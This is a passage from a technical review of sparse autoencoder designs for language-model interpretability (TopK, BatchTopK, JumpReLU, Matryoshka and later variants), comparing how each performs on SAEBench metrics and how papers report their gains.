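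P-annealing tackles the same problem by changing the penalty and keeping the ReLU encoder. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, replaced the sum of strengths with

$$\lambda_s \sum_i h_i^{\,p_s}$$

where $s$ is the training step. The exponent $p$ starts at 1, which gives the basic penalty, and later falls steadily to 0.2. At 0, every active latent would cost the same and the penalty would simply count them. With $p$ at 1, one latent at strength 4 costs as much as two at strength 2. With $p$ at 0.2, the single latent costs 1.32 and the pair costs 2.30, so training favours the single latent. Extra strength also becomes cheap: going from 4 to 5 adds 1 to the sum at the start of training but only 0.06 at the end.

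Training starts with $p$ above 0.2 because a low exponent creates many poor solutions where training can get stuck, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues saw in early experiments. Changing $p$ also changes the size of the sum, so at each step they rescale $\lambda$ using the latents' strengths in recent batches to keep the penalty's overall weight about the same. P-annealing changes only the penalty, so it can be combined with the Gated design.

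P-annealing should help the same metrics as the Gated design, but its penalty seems to favor absorption more than the basic penalty does. Suppose the token "short" contains "starts with S" and a word-specific direction, each at strength 1 and at right angles to the other. Two separate latents incur a total penalty of 2 in either case. One latent that covers both fires at strength 1.41, which incurs 1.41 under the basic penalty and 1.07 with $p$ at 0.2, so absorption reduces the penalty more under P-annealing. Yet the ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. A comparison at equal L0 uses a different $\lambda$ for each design, so the shape of the penalty alone doesn't determine which design shows more absorption.

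### TopK and BatchTopK

In June 2024 a team at OpenAI dropped the sparsity penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted a method from 2013 that limits the number of active latents directly. The encoder calculates a pre-activation for each latent, which is its value before the activation function. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

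$$h = \text{TopK}(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E)$$

The main loss is just the reconstruction error. It doesn't penalize activation strength, so it causes no shrinkage. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$, so matching two SAEs for sparsity takes no tuning.

However, a latent that never reaches the top $k$ receives no gradient from this loss and may stay dead. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures. Their remedy, AuxK, is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to approximate the SAE's reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. The approximation, $\hat{e}$, uses the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. AuxK adds $\alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the training loss, with $\alpha$ usually at 1/32. A latent counts as dead after about 10 million tokens without firing. AuxK increases training compute by about 10%. Together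 with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, it kept dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, which Gao and colleagues themselves considered probably suboptimal. A simple token has to use weakly active latents to reach $k$, and a complex one loses latents it needs. Because $k$ is fixed, each new active latent also displaces another. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether "yellow shovel" keeps the latents of "shovel" and adds some for "yellow". They note that this displacement prevents a TopK SAE from passing such a test.

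*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the quota by applying it to a whole training batch rather than to each token. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. The loss, including AuxK, is the same as for TopK.

Take an invented batch of two tokens and four latents, with $k$ at 2:

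| Token | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second | 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0.3 | 1 |

Both methods keep four values across the two tokens, so L0 averages 2 per token. TopK discards the value 3 from the first token and keeps the 0.3 from the second. BatchTopK keeps three latents on the first token and one on the second. If the pre-activations are the correct strengths and the decoder directions are at right angles, the squared error over both tokens is 9.09 for TopK and 0.18 for BatchTopK.

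This rule would make a latent's firing depend on the other texts in the batch. After training, BatchTopK therefore uses a single threshold for all latents, which is the average across many batches of the smallest value kept (1 in the example). L0 then equals $k$ only on average, and only for text similar to the training data. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80.

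BatchTopK allocates latents by the size of the pre-activations rather than by the number of concepts in a token. This lowers the total squared error, but it can miss weaker concepts. With the threshold at 1, a token that contains four concepts at strength 0.9 would activate no latents, so the SAE would miss all four.

TopK and BatchTopK should both improve loss recovered over the basic SAE at the same L0, with BatchTopK ahead. BatchTopK may also help sparse probing a little, since a general latent isn't displaced on a token where many latents are active. TopK forces some latents to fire weakly, which makes them harder to describe, but this would barely affect autointerp scores because autointerp concentrates on strong activations. Neither design removes the incentive for absorption. A latent that covers both "short" and "starts with S" frees a place for another latent, which helps most when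 $k$ is small.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced it to SAEs in July 2024. For a latent with pre-activation $z$ and threshold $\theta$, the activation is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \, H(z - \theta)$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A value below the threshold becomes zero, and a value above it passes through unchanged.

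Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 3 when its concept is present and up to 0.5 when it is absent. A ReLU would fire on many tokens where the concept is absent. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.5 would prevent this, but it would also reduce the latent's activation from 3 to 2.5 when the concept is present. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 prevents the false firings and keeps the activation at 3.

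The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_0$$

Ordinary training can't adjust the thresholds with this loss. If a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 3, moving the threshold to 0.51 doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. The loss jumps only when the threshold crosses a pre-activation.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by considering the average loss over all text. As the threshold moves, it crosses the pre-activations of a few tokens, so the average changes smoothly and has a gradient:

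$$\frac{\partial \, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I \mid z = \theta] - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and $I$ is how much the squared error grows when a latent on the threshold stops firing. Each lost firing also lowers the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$, so training raises the threshold when $\lambda$ is larger than $I$ and lowers it when $\lambda$ is smaller. In the simplest case, where the pre-activation is the correct strength and no other active latent overlaps, $I = \theta^2$. The threshold settles where $\theta^2 = \lambda$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.1.

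Training estimates this gradient from a batch using only the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The SAE uses the true jump to calculate its output, but the gradient calculation substitutes an artificial slope inside the window, a method called a straight-through estimator. The window's width, $\varepsilon$, is called the bandwidth. Too narrow a bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside the window, and too wide a bandwidth biases it by including tokens far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1.

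Reaching a chosen L0 takes trial and error. The penalty weight sets how useful a firing must be, but how many firings meet that threshold depends on the language model, the layer and the dictionary, so researchers have to train the SAE to find out. To compare SAEs at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used penalty weights of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B. Even after tuning, the actual L0 often matches the target only roughly. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), the JumpReLU SAEs grouped under an L0 of about 160 have actual values of 155, 150 and 125, depending on dictionary size.

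*Jumping Ahead* also offers a way around the sweep. It replaces the sparsity penalty with

$$\lambda \left( \frac{\|h\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

which is lowest when the number of active latents equals the target. SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained this way finished close to their targets, and reconstructed about as well as those with the original penalty.

JumpReLU should do well on loss recovered, SCR and TPP for the same reasons as the other designs without shrinkage. It should also behave much like BatchTopK, which after training is a JumpReLU with one shared threshold. A Gated SAE is also mathematically a JumpReLU, but trained with a different loss. JumpReLU training still encourages absorption, because the sparsity penalty is lower by $\lambda$ each time one latent is active instead of two.

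JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found these latents harder to interpret. The benchmark could miss this side effect because autointerp scores a random sample of latents, which would usually include none of them. They make up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 latents, or at most about 78. But 78 such latents would add at least 7.8 to the SAE's L0, about a fifth of a budget of 40.

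### Matryoshka BatchTopK

The changes described so far aim to improve reconstruction for a given number of active latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant, named after Russian nesting dolls, that accepts worse reconstruction to reduce absorption and related faults.

A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and makes several reconstructions of each activation vector. One uses only the first $m_1$ latents, the next uses the first $m_2$, and the last uses them all. Each initial group is called a prefix. The loss adds up the errors of all the reconstructions:

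$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \left( W_D^{(1:m)} h_{1:m} + b_D \right) \right\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes, $h_{1:m}$ contains the strengths of the first $m$ latents, and $W_D^{(1:m)}$ contains their directions. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues used five prefix sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK selects the active latents once from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the active latents within it.

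A small prefix has too few latents to cover every specific case, so its latents must be useful on many tokens. The loss also discourages later latents from absorbing the directions that earlier ones represent. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first prefix and the latent for "short" appears only in the last. As before, the token "short" contains both directions at strength 1, at right angles. If both latents fire, each of the first four reconstructions lacks only the "short" direction and has a squared error of 1, and the fifth has no error, for a total of 4. If the "short" latent has absorbed the letter direction and fires alone, each of the first four reconstructions lacks both directions and has a squared error of 2, for a total of 8. An ordinary SAE makes only the last reconstruction, which has no error in either case.

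This protection works only between latents that first appear in different prefixes. If two latents first appear in the same prefix, every reconstruction includes either both or neither, so absorption carries no extra penalty. It can therefore persist among the 34,816 latents that appear only in the last prefix.

Reconstruction is worse because the early latents are trained for five goals at once. Their directions must work for the small prefixes as well as the full dictionary, and the SAE often uses two active latents where an absorbing SAE would need one. The early latents also account for most of the L0. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32, leaving ten for the other 94% of the dictionary. The drop in reconstruction was small in the main experiments, with 70% of the variance explained at an L0 of 40, compared with 72%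 for BatchTopK.

Bussmann and colleagues tried several ways of balancing the goals. Giving more weight to the larger prefixes restored the language model's predictive performance to about BatchTopK's level, but made absorption and SCR worse. Using fewer prefixes also brings the design closer to BatchTopK. They also tested random prefix sizes, drawn anew for each batch from a truncated Pareto distribution. In principle, this gives a smoother ordering from general to specific, without the sharp boundaries of fixed groups. Random sizes did about as well as fixed sizes or slightly worse on their metrics, so they kept fixed sizes for the main experiments.

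The Matryoshka design should improve the absorption score most directly. Sparse probing with one latent should also benefit, because a general latent without gaps is a better classifier, and SCR, TPP and RAVEL should benefit if each concept depends on fewer latents. Loss recovered should fall. The benchmark suits the design well because it tests professions, languages and first letters, which are the kind of broad concepts that training pushes the early latents to represent. A benchmark of rare and specific concepts might favour Matryoshka much less, since the specific latents have to share the L0 that the early latents leave.

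### The settings that researchers tune

Every design adds settings of its own. The values below are ones that the original papers used.

| Design | Settings | How a researcher reaches a chosen L0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | penalty weight $\lambda$ | tunes $\lambda$ |
| Gated | penalty weight $\lambda$ on the gate values | tunes $\lambda$ |
| P-annealing | starting $\lambda$; final exponent (0.2); when the exponent starts to fall; number of recent batches used to rescale $\lambda$ | tunes the starting $\lambda$ |
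| TopK | $k$; number of dead latents in AuxK (512); AuxK weight (1/32); tokens before a latent counts as dead (10 million) | sets $k$ |
| BatchTopK | the same as TopK | sets $k$; exact only on average |
| JumpReLU | penalty weight $\lambda$; bandwidth (0.001); starting threshold (0.001) | tunes $\lambda$, or uses the penalty with a target |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | the same as BatchTopK; number, sizes and weights of the prefixes; fixed or random sizes | sets $k$; exact only on average |

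General training settings also matter, and the best values may differ between designs, so a shared learning rate may keep some designs from performing their best. SAEBench used a shared rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. For JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used $7 \times 10^{-5}$ and trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as SAEBench. For TopK, Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable learning rate falls as the dictionary grows.

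Designs without a direct control for L0 also need a rule for matching their sparsity to that of the other designs. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which compares eight types of dictionary on a model trained to play Othello, first finds the best-scoring configuration of each type. It averages their L0 values, which gives about 219, and then takes from each type the configuration closest to that average, whatever its score. This removes most of the difference in sparsity, but a type that works best at a much lower L0 is still at a disadvantage.

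### Designs in use in 2026

JumpReLU and Matryoshka training now often appear together. The largest recent public collection, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), contains JumpReLU SAEs and related models for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its training combined the target-L0 penalty with a version of the Matryoshka loss, reportedly with randomly sampled prefixes. It also penalized latents that fire too often, which addresses a side effect that the original JumpReLU paper had left open. Because Gemma Scope 2 combines several changes, its scores can't show what any one of them contributes.

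Researchers use these SAEs as ready-made tools, as Bolik and colleagues did in their study of word combinations. JumpReLU also remains a standard baseline for new designs, including the one in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. Gated and P-annealing SAEs now seem to serve mainly as baselines.

TopK is still in use, sometimes with a different activation function after training. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses a TopK SAE trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o with $k$ at 64. For its classifiers, the paper replaces TopK with a JumpReLU that has one shared threshold, so that each latent's activation no longer depends on the others. At inference, the modified SAE works like a BatchTopK SAE, although it was trained with TopK's stricter limit on active latents per input.

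The same choices arise for transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests for latents that detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens. A plain TopK transcoder and a Matryoshka one had identical AUC on this classification task. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the target pair in 21.7% of cases for Matryoshka and 2.6% for TopK.

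## Which variant wins on which metric

For SAEBench's own comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained 252 SAEs, all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They trained each of the seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using every combination of three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640).

Sparsity was harder to match because the four designs with a sparsity penalty can miss their target L0. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, which reuses SAEs from this collection, lists an L0 of 1,272, twice the highest target, for a ReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compare the designs across ranges of L0 rather than at single values.

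### The winners in SAEBench's own comparison

The table shows results for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues focus on this size because the designs differ most clearly there.

| Metric | Leading design | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK, at L0 below 100 | TopK second, Matryoshka fifth, ReLU last |
| Autointerp | none named | scores rise with dictionary size for every design |
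| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka at L0 of 40 to 200 | ReLU has the highest score overall, at L0 above 200 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | P-annealing beats Gated; ReLU last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| Unlearning | none named | ReLU about level with the others |

Matryoshka leads on five of the eight metrics, but only at L0 values of roughly 40 to 200. Above 200 it often loses its lead, and its advantage on SCR doesn't appear on Pythia-160M.

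The variants rank differently on loss recovered. At L0 below 100, the order from best to worst is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka is fifth of seven, so a researcher who looked only at this metric might well have dropped it. At L0 between 100 and 500, most variants are about level, with P-annealing and ReLU still behind. Gated recovers more loss than P-annealing but has more absorption.

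Sparse probing results deserve little weight when comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the scores fall in a narrow range and differ little across designs, dictionary sizes or sparsity levels. They also point out that Gao and colleagues had called their own probing metric noisy even with 61 tasks. The metric does distinguish an SAE from no SAE, since every SAE clearly beats the raw activation vector.

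Matryoshka's lead is far larger on SCR and absorption, where Karvonen and colleagues put it at 30 to 40%. They give each design's scores only in charts and don't say whether the margin is in percentage points or relative to the other designs' scores. The two can differ widely. Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced the Matryoshka design, report an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. That is a drop of 44 percentage points, or 90% in relative terms. On SAEBench's reversed scale, where higher is better, the same result is a rise from 0.51 to 0.95, or 86%.

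Autointerp and unlearning have no clear winner. On autointerp, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka scored about the same as BatchTopK and higher than many of the other designs. The unlearning metric uses a single set of biology questions, because Gemma-2-2B scored too low on the other available test sets for a drop in accuracy to mean much.

The ranking also doesn't show whether an SAE is the right tool. Karvonen and colleagues note that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. They kept those tasks to cover a range of abilities.

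### Proposals that target absorption

The Matryoshka paper reports much the same wins as SAEBench, but it adds more detail than confirmation because the two papers describe nearly the same experiment. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both. For the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents, each at a different L0 from 20 to 320. They took the other six designs from SAEBench's public collection and used SAEBench's evaluations.

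At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. Matryoshka also had the best SCR and TPP scores of the seven designs. On sparse probing, it beat BatchTopK at every L0 but beat all the other designs only at lower L0s. It took about 50% longer to train than a standard SAE. Because the comparison holds the number of training tokens fixed, the other designs got no extra training or latents to make up for this.

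Even within the Matryoshka family, the winner depends on the metric. Bussmann and colleagues tested two more versions of their design on SAEBench metrics. One used ten prefixes instead of five, which gave slightly less absorption but much worse loss recovered and autointerp scores. The other prevented the larger reconstructions from influencing how the earlier latents learned. It had less absorption at low L0 but did worse on loss recovered, sparse probing and SCR. The baselines kept the benchmark's shared settings, with no similar search over variants.

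Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) add token masking to the Matryoshka design in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. They replace a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before the language model processes the text. The masking is meant to break up the regular pairings of concepts that lead to absorption. They train SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values of 20, 40, 80 and 160, with and without masking, on both of SAEBench's language models.

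They conclude that masking consistently improves performance across all their metrics, but the results in their tables are more mixed. Across five metrics and four L0 values, masking wins 14 of 20 comparisons on Pythia-160M and 10 of 20 on Gemma-2-2B. The clearest gain is in absorption at an L0 of 20, where the score (higher is better) rises from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B.

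These results depend heavily on L0. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, masking wins on four of the five metrics, with gains of 7 points on SCR and 4 on sparse probing. At each of the other three L0 values, it wins on only two. Reporting only the results at an L0 of 40 would be accurate but would overstate how consistently masking wins.

Some of the differences are also too small to be meaningful. All eight scores for variance explained on Gemma-2-2B are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests that low-precision arithmetic rounded them. In three of the four comparisons, the scores with and without masking differ by exactly 1/256.

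*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the relation between general and specific concepts into the SAE. Each latent can have a parent, and it can fire only when its parent fires. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to parents with more remaining reconstruction error. The loss sums the errors at successive levels of the tree, much as the Matryoshka loss sums those of its prefixes.

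One paper compared Tree SAEs with TopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs were about level with Matryoshka on absorption and splitting. They did slightly worse than Matryoshka on composition, the merging of separate concepts into one latent, which the paper measures by how similar each decoder direction is to its nearest neighbour. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, reconstructed best but did worse than TopK on both absorption and splitting.

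The Tree SAE's clearest win is on a metric that Cao and colleagues devised. Earlier work treated two latents as parent and child if the parent fired whenever the child did. Cao and colleagues show that this test accepts false pairs. For example, a latent for time expressions such as "weekdays" and "morning" also fired weakly on political words such as "Republican", so it passed as the parent of a latent for politics. For their metric, they train a probe to recognise when the child fires, then check whether the decoder directions of both latents are among the five most closely aligned with the probe.

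The objection to the old test is sound, and the new one rejects the political example. But Cao and colleagues designed the Tree SAE's structure and loss to satisfy the conditions that the metric checks, and the other designs weren't built for this. A win here therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but not that Tree SAEs are better for some other purpose. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that Tree SAEs have many more dead latents than the other designs.

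### Proposals that push latents apart

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) adds a penalty when decoder directions are too similar to each other. For example, the penalty applies if the latent for "short" contains much of the direction of the "starts with S" latent. *OrtSAE* reports 65% less absorption, 15% less composition, 9% more distinct features and a 6% better SCR score than traditional SAEs, and similar performance on other downstream tasks.

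The penalty acts directly on overlap between decoder directions, and SAEBench's absorption score also measures how much of a letter's direction other latents contain. SCR measures something further from the training objective, and its percentage gain is about a tenth of the gain on absorption, though the two metrics use different scales.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) penalises a different kind of overlap. A second, much smaller SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions from a few shared parts. Training penalises the main SAE for every direction that is easy to rebuild, which pushes it toward latents that aren't mixtures of shared parts. Levinson trained the main SAE with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on GPT-2 large, tried nine settings of the penalty, and chose the best mainly by how often pairs of latents fire together beyond chance.

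This co-occurrence fell by 7.5% in the chosen SAE. As a separate check, Levinson used fuzzing, a form of autointerp in which a judge model reads a latent's description and tries to distinguish a real example from one whose most strongly activating tokens have been replaced with random ones. Scores range from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, a reported gain of 7.6%, and the new latent scored higher in 51.6% of matched pairs, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

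The 7.5% reduction also depends on the choice of baseline. It is relative to a single baseline with a co-occurrence of 2.27 × 10⁻³. Levinson separately trained four more baselines, which averaged 2.15 × 10⁻³. The chosen SAE comes to about 2.10 × 10⁻³, only 2.3% below that average. The four additional baselines are much closer to one another than to the first, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Splitting a latent in a way that makes sense to a reader can lower the fuzzing score that is meant to confirm the improvement. In Levinson's examples, the baseline had one latent for the word "too", which scored 0.727. The new SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", which scored 0.681 and 0.174.

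### A proposal that targets reconstruction

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* replaces the fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all the latents. It copies the weights of a pretrained SAE, then fine-tunes all the parameters at about the same L0. This adds only 20 parameters and requires about 4% as much training as the original SAE.

Its gains depend heavily on the starting SAE. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the reconstruction error of 47 of the 51 SAEBench SAEs it started from. For a ReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 501, the error fell by 75%. In the paper's five main comparisons with JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, the error fell by 0.9% to 13.3%.

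ReLU has the most room for improvement, since it came last on loss recovered in SAEBench's own comparison. With 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 40 or 80, the upgraded ReLU SAE closes about 80% of the gap in reconstruction accuracy between ReLU and an ordinary TopK SAE, a method from 2024.

Extra training alone could have produced the gain, so the paper includes a control that many others lack: a second set of SAEs given the same fine-tuning with the activation function frozen. For a ReLU SAE, the error (multiplied by 100) fell from 2.60 to 2.54 with the frozen function and to 1.69 with the trainable one. The trainable function therefore accounts for 93% of the total improvement.

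### What each paper reported

The table gives the set-up behind each paper's main results. It omits the paper by Korznikov and colleagues because its headline figures summarise tests across several models and layers.

| Paper | Language model | Latents | L0 | Repeated runs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 20 to 320 | none stated | SAEBench's public SAEs, not retuned |
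| Narayanaswamy and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B | 4,096 | 20 to 160 | none stated | the same design without masking, not retuned |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 32 to 80 | none stated | trained anew with shared settings |
| Levinson | GPT-2 large | 20,480 | 64 | four extra baselines | BatchTopK without the penalty, not retuned |
| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B | 4,096 to 65,536 | about 20 to 1,272 | three fine-tuning runs per SAE | public SAEs, not retuned |

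No paper in the table searched for the best settings for its baselines. Using the same settings for the baselines and the new method isolates the new method's effect, but that method usually has an extra setting that its developers did tune. Only two of the papers repeated any training runs, so we can't directly tell whether most of these gains exceed noise.

The next table compares the papers' coverage with SAEBench's eight metrics. Variance explained and cross-entropy loss count here as versions of loss recovered.

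| Paper | SAEBench metrics covered | Metrics left out | Main claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | loss recovered, autointerp, sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning | absorption of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK |
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues | loss recovered, sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP | autointerp, RAVEL, unlearning | absorption score up by 2.4 to 3.8 points at an L0 of 20 |
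| Cao and colleagues | loss recovered, autointerp, absorption | sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, unlearning | more valid parent and child pairs; absorption level with Matryoshka |
| Levinson | loss recovered; fuzzing in place of SAEBench's autointerp | sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, unlearning | co-occurrence down 7.5%, fuzzing score up 7.6% |
| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | loss recovered; one probing check | autointerp, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, unlearning | error down 75% for one ReLU SAE, and 0.9 to 13.3% for JumpReLU and TopK |

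All five papers leave out RAVEL and unlearning. The missing RAVEL result matters little for Matryoshka, because SAEBench's own comparison includes one, and Matryoshka leads there too. The other four designs have no such result.

Some papers explain their choice of metrics. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* targets reconstruction at a given sparsity and says it doesn't study how the change affects interpretability. Its only check on the latents compares probes that use the whole dictionary, which scored 93.69% before the upgrade and 93.71% after. This shows that the information is still there, but not whether a concept sits in one latent or in hundreds, which single-latent sparse probing measures. Narayanaswamy and colleagues plan to add autointerp in future work. Bussmann and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Levinson give no reason for the metrics they leave out.

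Other papers that use SAEBench are also selective. *AbsTopK* (2025) drops autointerp because others have questioned its reliability. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses SCR to test whether latents are useful for interpretability, since accurate reconstruction doesn't show this. It reports higher SCR scores than a standard baseline at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports three absorption measures on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values of 8 to 64, and finds less absorption than in selected baselines.

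Each of these decisions is reasonable on its own. A paper about absorption should measure absorption, and a researcher who distrusts a metric has good grounds to leave it out. But across the papers, each design has results mainly on the metrics it was meant to improve. A missing score could mean that the design did badly, that it did no better than before, or that nobody ran the test.

### How several designs can each be the best

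All of the following statements are accurate:

- Matryoshka leads on the most SAEBench metrics, among seven designs on Gemma-2-2B at L0 of 40 to 200.
- BatchTopK recovers the most loss in the same comparison, at L0 below 100.
- A ReLU SAE has the highest score for probing with one latent in the same comparison, at L0 above 200.
- Matching Pursuit reconstructs activations best among the four designs that Cao and colleagues tested on GPT-2 small.
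- Tree SAEs contain the most valid parent and child pairs in that same test.
- Matryoshka with masking has less absorption than Matryoshka without it at an L0 of 20, on both language models.

These statements are compatible because each applies to a specific metric, L0 range and set of competing variants. They seem to conflict only when a title, abstract or later citation shortens one to "the best SAE".

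Readers also can't rank these claims by the size of the gain. OrtSAE has 65% less absorption than traditional SAEs, and Matryoshka has 90% less than BatchTopK at one L0. These percentages start from different baselines and may come from different settings, so they don't show that Matryoshka has less absorption than OrtSAE. Papers also measure absorption in different ways. SAEBench's main score includes partial absorption, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues report full absorption, which *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* describes as counting only complete cases.

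Only a direct comparison could settle such questions, and papers that propose new variants seldom test them against other recent ones. Levinson describes OrtSAE as a related method with the same motivation but doesn't test it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* leaves Gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs to future work, so its gains come from comparisons that exclude the SAEBench leader on loss recovered and the leader on five other metrics.

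## How sparsity, dictionary size and training length change the ranking

A design that scores best on a metric does so at the L0, dictionary size and number of training tokens the researcher chose. Changing any of the three changes the scores and sometimes which design scores best.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports SAEBench scores for ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs at two dictionary sizes, several sparsity levels and training budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Each score comes from one training run, so patterns that repeat across several SAEs deserve more weight than a single difference between two scores.

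### How each metric moves with L0

The table shows Ghosh and colleagues' six ReLU SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents and trained on Gemma-2-2B activations from 500 million tokens. They differ only in the weight of the sparsity penalty. Higher is better in every column after the first.

| L0 | Loss recovered | Autointerp | Absorption score | RAVEL | TPP, 20 latents | SCR, 20 latents | Sparse probing, one latent |
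|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.964 | 0.849 | 0.726 | 0.484 | 0.010 | 0.207 | 0.806 |
| 163 | 0.977 | 0.802 | 0.746 | 0.521 | 0.017 | 0.273 | 0.800 |
| 271 | 0.984 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.554 | 0.021 | 0.283 | 0.796 |
| 564 | 0.990 | 0.749 | 0.890 | 0.594 | 0.027 | 0.277 | 0.805 |
| 914 | 0.993 | 0.734 | 0.942 | 0.637 | 0.030 | 0.261 | 0.808 |
| 1,290 | 0.995 | 0.712 | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.805 |

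Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP all improve as more latents fire, while autointerp gets steadily worse. SCR peaks at intermediate sparsity, and sparse probing barely changes.

Karvonen and colleagues saw much the same in their own SAEs, although sparse probing sometimes worked best at a moderate L0. To their surprise, SAEs scored better on TPP and RAVEL at L0 values above 400, well outside the usual range. They suspect that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into one latent, which makes the concepts hard to separate. The more accurate reconstruction at higher L0 may also contribute to the RAVEL result. Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, so the language model has to complete the sentence from the reconstruction alone.

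No single L0 suits every metric. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

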